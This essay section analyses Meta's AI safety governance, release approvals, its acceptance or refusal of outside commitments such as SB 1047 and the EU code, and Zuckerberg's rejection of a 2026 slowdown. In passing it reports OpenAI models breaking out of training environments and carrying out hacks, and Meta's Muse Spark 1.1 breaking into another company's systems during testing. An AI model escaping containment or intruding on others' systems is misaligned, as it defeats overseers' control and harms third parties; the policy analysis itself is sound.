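### Who approves a release

In the first framework, an unnamed leadership team approved each release. The second is more specific but slightly inconsistent. Under one passage, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk makes the decision. Under a later one, the chief AI officer supervises the director and must approve the release, so in practice Wang, who holds that post, has the final say below Zuckerberg.

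Wang also runs the organisation that builds the models, so he is responsible for their success as well as for judging whether they are safe enough to sell. The person best placed to disagree with him works for him. Other parts of Meta periodically review the process, and staff can report violations confidentially, but the framework gives neither the reviewers nor the staff a veto. If Wang's beliefs about danger influence any decisions at Meta, they probably influence these safety judgments.

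The named officials' authority over experiments inside the company is less clear. Blunt Rochester asked who at Meta may approve running a model with reduced safeguards against hacking. The framework describes testing models without refusals but does not specify whose permission the testers need.

One release offers slight evidence that safety testing can delay a product. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it held back the most powerful reasoning mode until it finished additional safety tests, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). It also said the mode was "coming shortly", so it evidently expected the mode to pass.

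In August 2026 Zuckerberg placed the board above Wang. The independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each model met them. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, described them as a new independent board committee that would audit releases. He called it a meaningful internal check, though not a surrender of control.

Zuckerberg did not say in the essay whether the review would happen before or after a release, or what would happen if the directors found a violation. He named no members, so it is unclear whether Andreessen, the director who wrote dismissively about AI doom, is one. The directors' power over the criteria could matter more than their review of individual models, because directors who approved the 50 per cent limit on misaligned behaviour would have little ground to object to a model that scored 48 per cent.

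Meta seems not to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, although the second calls for a review at least once a year. Under the published text, the chief AI officer and the director still confirm changes to the rules, and no release decision is assigned to the board. Zuckerberg has resisted moving such decisions outside the company. In September, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said that each AI company must make sure its own technology is safe, and he distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown. If Wang and Zuckerberg both wanted to release a model, only board members would have any formal standing within Meta to object, and Zuckerberg can replace them.

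## Which outside commitments Meta accepted and which it refused

Outside commitments are one of the few checks on Meta that Zuckerberg does not control. He can change Meta's framework and replace its directors, but he cannot rewrite a law, and breaking a public promise would cause him at least some embarrassment. Since 2023 Meta has accepted most of the voluntary safety promises governments requested and has fought some of the laws. Its refusal of the European Union's code of practice is a partial exception, because the code was voluntary and most of Meta's large rivals signed it.

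| Date | Commitment, law or proposal | Legal force | Meta | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on the risk of extinction | None | Zuckerberg and LeCun did not sign | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, as did Microsoft's technology chief |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | None | Accepted | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft accepted; xAI had only just launched |
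| May 2024 | Frontier Model Forum | None | Joined | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded it in 2023; xAI did not join them |
| May 2024 | Seoul safety commitments | None | Accepted | All five accepted |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Binding, had it passed | Opposed | OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did trade groups that included Microsoft; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill; Elon Musk of xAI supported it |
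| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Refused | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed one chapter of three |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding | Reportedly lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead; trade groups that included Google and Microsoft opposed it |
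| July 2026 | EU code on marking AI-generated content | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Signed | More than 180 organisations signed |
| September 2026 | Coordinated slowdown | None | Refused | Anthropic proposed it; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported it |

### Promises without a regulator

Clegg represented Meta at the White House on 21 July 2023, three days after the company released Llama 2. Meta and six other companies promised to have employees and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about dangers, to protect unreleased weights from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so they did not apply to Llama 2. The promise about theft covered only unreleased weights, so it did not stop Meta from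 publishing weights.

The subjects for testing included biological weapons, hacking and a model's capacity to copy itself. Meta therefore agreed in 2023 to pay attention to self-copying, a loss-of-control risk, but left it out of its own framework a year and a half later. Its leaders' doubts did not stop them from signing the document, though they may not have taken the promise very seriously, since nobody had the power to enforce it.

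At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, went further and promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper, this is the most drastic promise Meta has made about AI, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. That week Meta also joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety research and information about threats.

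Signing the May 2023 statement on extinction required only agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company that objected only to the burden of commitments could have let its chief executive sign. LeCun publicly disagreed with the statement, and Zuckerberg did not sign it, although that alone does not prove that he disagreed.

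### California and the campaign money

SB 1047 would have let a regulator and the courts enforce promises like these. The final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, pay for annual audits, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. The largest Llama 3.1 model had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, so for Meta the bill concerned future models.

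Meta reasonably objected that the bill would discourage developers from publishing weights. The original developer stayed responsible for a retrained copy unless someone else had spent at least $10 million retraining it. If a criminal had spent a few hundred dollars removing Llama's refusals, Meta would have been responsible for the result. The amended shutdown rule was less strict for open developers, since it did not cover copies outside their control.

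LeCun also wrote that SB 1047 rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. This is the clearest case of someone at Meta citing doubts about existential risk as a reason to oppose a specific rule. But OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, even though Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. So Meta would very likely have opposed the bill whatever LeCun thought about extinction.

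Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown rule and the duty of reasonable care. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights does not make a company liable for what others do with them. Meta's milder reaction to SB 53 fits its complaint about SB 1047 much better than it fits disbelief in catastrophic risk, because SB 53 explicitly covers such risk, including loss of control.

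By then Meta was trying to influence who would write the next such law. In August and September 2025 it set up two political committees, one for California and another for state elections across the country, to back candidates of either party who favoured the AI industry. It reportedly planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million that February to a group campaigning for AI safeguards. A separate industry fund, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, a Meta director.

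The campaign money is weak evidence about anyone's view of catastrophe. State legislatures also regulate privacy, discrimination and chatbots for children, and Meta has reasons to care about all of these. Its lobbying in 2025 for a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws is weak evidence for the same reason. Google, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly wanted the ban too, while Amodei opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

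### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models but gives little detail on how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts therefore wrote a more detailed code of practice, described in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

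Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the EU's AI Code of Practice came out, that Meta would not sign it. According to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures, which he didn't identify, went far beyond the AI Act. He shared the worry of a number of European businesses that this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". He did not dispute that AI could cause a catastrophe.

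The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters, only one of which has much to do with catastrophic risk.

| Chapter | Whom it concerns | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All suppliers of general-purpose models | Documentation of the model on a standard form |
| Copyright | All suppliers of general-purpose models | A policy for complying with EU copyright law |
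| Safety and Security | Suppliers of the few most advanced models | Assessment and reduction of "systemic" risks |

EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over a model among systemic risks. Signing the third chapter would therefore have committed Meta to work on loss of control, which it had just left out of its own framework.

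The copyright chapter was also awkward for Meta, because authors were suing it for training Llama on pirated books. The chapter asks companies not to train on pirated material and to respect creators who opt out, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta on the main claim but stressed that other authors with better arguments might win. Anthropic faced a similar lawsuit over pirated books but still signed all three chapters.

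According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can sign the code but opt out of a chapter, though it then loses the code's benefits on that subject. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and complained that the rest of the code would harm innovation. Meta could have done the same if it objected only to the copyright rules, or signed the other two chapters if it objected only to the rules on catastrophic risks. It signed nothing, so Kaplan's complaint about the code as a whole probably explains the refusal better than an objection to either subject alone. It's also possible that Meta objected to two chapters for unrelated reasons and saw no point in signing only the third.

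Meta's dispute with the EU also began before the code. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep an upcoming Llama model with image understanding out of the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. That dispute was mostly about whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. Given this history, Meta might have refused the code without thinking hard about the risks it covers.

#### What Meta still owes

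Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still comply with the Act. Article 53 requires it to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Under Article 55, suppliers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times that many, and as Constantin noted, the open-source exemption does not cover such models.

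In its guidance, the Commission tells companies that haven't signed the code to show compliance by other means and report those means to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. It suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with the code's, so Meta may end up explaining its measures by reference to the code it rejected. Meta may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what Meta does.

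Signing the code would have bound Meta less tightly than Kaplan implied. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office promised not to treat early signatories as having broken the code if they needed time to carry it out in full. But a signatory does accept that the AI Office will check its conduct against a detailed list that other people wrote.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, inspect models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 3 per cent of a full year's turnover at that rate would be about $7 billion. Models that were on the European market before August 2025, which would include the Llama family, generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Newer models,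 such as the Muse family, have no grace period if Meta offers them in the EU.

#### Since the refusal

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office expected companies by then to have signed the code or met its three chapters in another way. Suppliers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

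It is not publicly known whether Meta was one of the 30. The Commission did not name them, and Meta did not reply when the news site Euractiv asked, according to Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explained that the requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. In November the Commission sent further questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the code (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Signing has therefore not kept companies from being questioned. There is no public evidence yet that refusing to sign has harmed Meta.

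Meta did sign a different European code in July 2026, on marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it. PPC Land pointed out that the underlying duties applied from 2 August whether or not a company signed, and that a company that didn't sign would have had to prove to authorities in several countries that its own methods were good enough. Meta accepted these terms for marking content, which is a technical task and fairly easy to define, but has not accepted almost the same terms offered in 2025 for general-purpose models.

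### The slowdown Zuckerberg rejected

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could keep up. He called this "pacing the frontier". That summer OpenAI models had broken out of their training environments and carried out two hacks, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had just accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei wanted shared standards, independent evaluators, international cooperation and a narrow government waiver from competition law. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him.

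Zuckerberg answered on X on 15 September without naming Anthropic. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) quotes his two arguments about incentives. He repeated his essay's point that people will not want agents that are misaligned with them, and he added that laboratories "face significant liability if their models cause harm". He also called third-party testing and auditing best practice, said that Meta already did this in several areas, and wanted more evaluators to choose from.

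A few days later Zuckerberg told the journalist Joanna Stern that there was no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" and that each lab should take the time it needs when it sees a problem. In *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, Stern (2026) took this to mean that every AI company can police itself. Zuckerberg also complained again about rhetoric "filled with doom", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), and said there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". He rejected a slowdown again in October, speaking to the Financial Times.

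#### Do the incentives reach the danger?

The argument about customers works well for products but is weak for anything that happens before a product exists. Nobody had bought the OpenAI models that broke out of their training environments, and Meta was still testing Muse Spark 1.1 when it broke into another company's systems. A system that improves itself inside a laboratory, which is roughly what worries Amodei most, also has no customers who could leave.

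Liability does not depend on customers, but it has a limit, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a disaster would cost a hundred times the company's value, the threat of a lawsuit reflects about one hundredth of the harm, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Lawsuits are also slow. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion, roughly four weeks of revenue at its recent rate, to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled the public about the dangers of its apps to children. The states' complaint was that the prospect of liability had not made Meta careful enough in time.

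Zuckerberg's appeal to liability is also in tension with Meta's campaign against SB 1047, since one of Meta's main objections was the bill's liability for open models. The two positions are compatible if he thinks that ordinary law already deters enough and that the bill would have gone too far. But ordinary law is weakest for the practice that most sets Meta apart, releasing models for people to download. After an attack with a downloaded model, a victim would have to show that Meta was responsible for what a stranger did with a file it had given away.

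#### What the Muse delay shows

Zuckerberg cited Meta's own conduct as evidence that a laboratory can restrain itself. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and had not called for everyone else to do so first.

The public knows little about this delay beyond what Meta's leaders have said, and they haven't given the original launch date or said which tests the agent failed. A delay is plausible because an agent that spends its users' money has to resist web pages that try to hijack it, and a widely reported theft in its first week might have ruined the product. Since Meta had this commercial reason to wait, the delay is good evidence for Zuckerberg's point about customers but hardly any evidence about catastrophe.

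Meta also kept improving its underlying models while it held back a product. It released three new versions of Muse Spark between July and early September, the last shortly before the agent came out. Amodei was asking companies to slow development of the models themselves.

#### One refusal

In *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) reports the critics' reply that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, because if one company keeps going, the others have to speed up again or let it pass them. She also quotes an X user who said Zuckerberg "was never going to play along".

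One company's refusal to pause matters less the further behind it is. If the leading laboratories were eight months ahead of Meta and all paused for six, Meta could continue at its old pace and still be two months behind when they restarted. If they were only two months ahead, Meta would catch up after two months and lead by four at the end of the pause. Llama 4 was so far behind in 2025 that Meta's refusal would have made little difference then. The critics had a much better case by October 2026, when Meta launched Muse Wonder and Zuckerberg said the company had reached the frontier.

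There were other obstacles besides Meta. Chinese laboratories would also have had to agree. Amodei wanted a government waiver, but the president told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that warnings of an AI takeover were "a hoax". OpenAI said that the companies needed no waiver and that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, which they could do without Meta.

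Huang took nearly the same position as Zuckerberg. He said that a company should pause if its own product was unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company competing to build AI, so Huang has an obvious interest in fast development. So does Zuckerberg, given how much Meta was spending on computing for AI.

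### What Zuckerberg offered the government instead

His August essay had already proposed a different arrangement, in which leading laboratories would give the US government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend it technical staff. Government engineers could then look for and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before the finished model reached the public. He also wanted laboratories to help secure that infrastructure themselves and to work with the police against people who misuse their systems.

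This is more than Meta had offered before. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to new models before release, but Meta announced no such agreement at the time. The proposal makes good sense for hacking, because defenders would get months instead of weeks to find the security flaws the new model could exploit. It is less useful for biology, where there is no patch to install.

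However, testers can learn little about the final model from a checkpoint that fails a dangerous task, because models can gain important abilities late in training, especially when developers teach them to reason and use tools. The government would get early access but no right to block a release. Zuckerberg preferred close collaboration to a fixed review period and warned that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could let foreign laboratories get ahead. But he thought taking extra time might lead to safer solutions where American companies were more than a few months ahead, and he accepted that the government might sometimes use an advanced system before the public could.

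Readers can guess Meta's position on a bill from the principles in the essay, though it does not name any bill. Zuckerberg would oppose mandatory delays, limits on foreign open models and restrictions on learning from other companies' models, and he would keep export controls on chips.

In August he was also more open to coordination than he sounded in September. He wrote in the essay that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if AI systems working to improve themselves showed any sign of harmful behaviour. He also suggested that an industry-wide version of Meta's new board review would be helpful. Perhaps he saw no such sign in September, or perhaps he disliked a slowdown that a competitor had designed. He has not said what sign would be enough.

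### Three explanations

Disbelief in catastrophic risk among Meta's leaders explains only some of the company's choices. It is consistent with their not signing the extinction statement, LeCun's attack on SB 1047 and Zuckerberg's remarks about doom. It does not explain why Meta accepted the Seoul commitments, which deal almost entirely with severe risks, or why it refused the European code's chapters on documentation and copyright. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed the whole code although none of them is known for fearing extinction, so a company evidently did not need worried leaders to sign.

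The burden on open weights explains Meta's opposition to SB 1047 very well, but it only partly explains Meta's refusal to sign the European code. Mistral publishes weights and signed all three chapters. It had less at stake in the third, which applies only to the most advanced models, but Google also signed, and it publishes the weights of some smaller models. Open weights cannot explain Meta's rejection of a slowdown at all, because a slowdown would have applied equally to closed models, and Meta's best models were closed by then.

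Dislike of binding rules fits more of the cases, but not all of them. Meta signed the European code on marking content, which leads to a binding law, and refused a slowdown that no law would have enforced. It has mostly resisted letting anyone else decide whether its models are safe enough to build or release. The Seoul commitments, which it accepted, let each company set its own limits. Meta can choose its outside testers, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the directors who review its releases. Under SB 1047, a court might have decided whether Meta had taken reasonable care. Under the European code on general-purpose AI, the AI Office would have monitored it, and in a slowdown its competitors would have had a say in its pace. Any company might prefer to judge itself, and Zuckerberg may feel this more strongly than most because he has controlled Meta for two decades.

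Some companies whose executives fear catastrophe also refused some of what Meta refused. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and xAI rejected two of the three European chapters, so leaders did not have to doubt catastrophic risk to make those decisions. Among the large American developers discussed here, Meta was the only one to refuse the European safety chapter and the only one to publicly reject the slowdown.

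Zuckerberg's beliefs probably mattered most in the decision to refuse the slowdown. A chief executive who worried about catastrophic risk might still have refused, because he expected China to cheat or did not trust Anthropic to design the terms. But he would have had trouble arguing, as Zuckerberg did, that customers and lawsuits would be enough to keep the industry safe.
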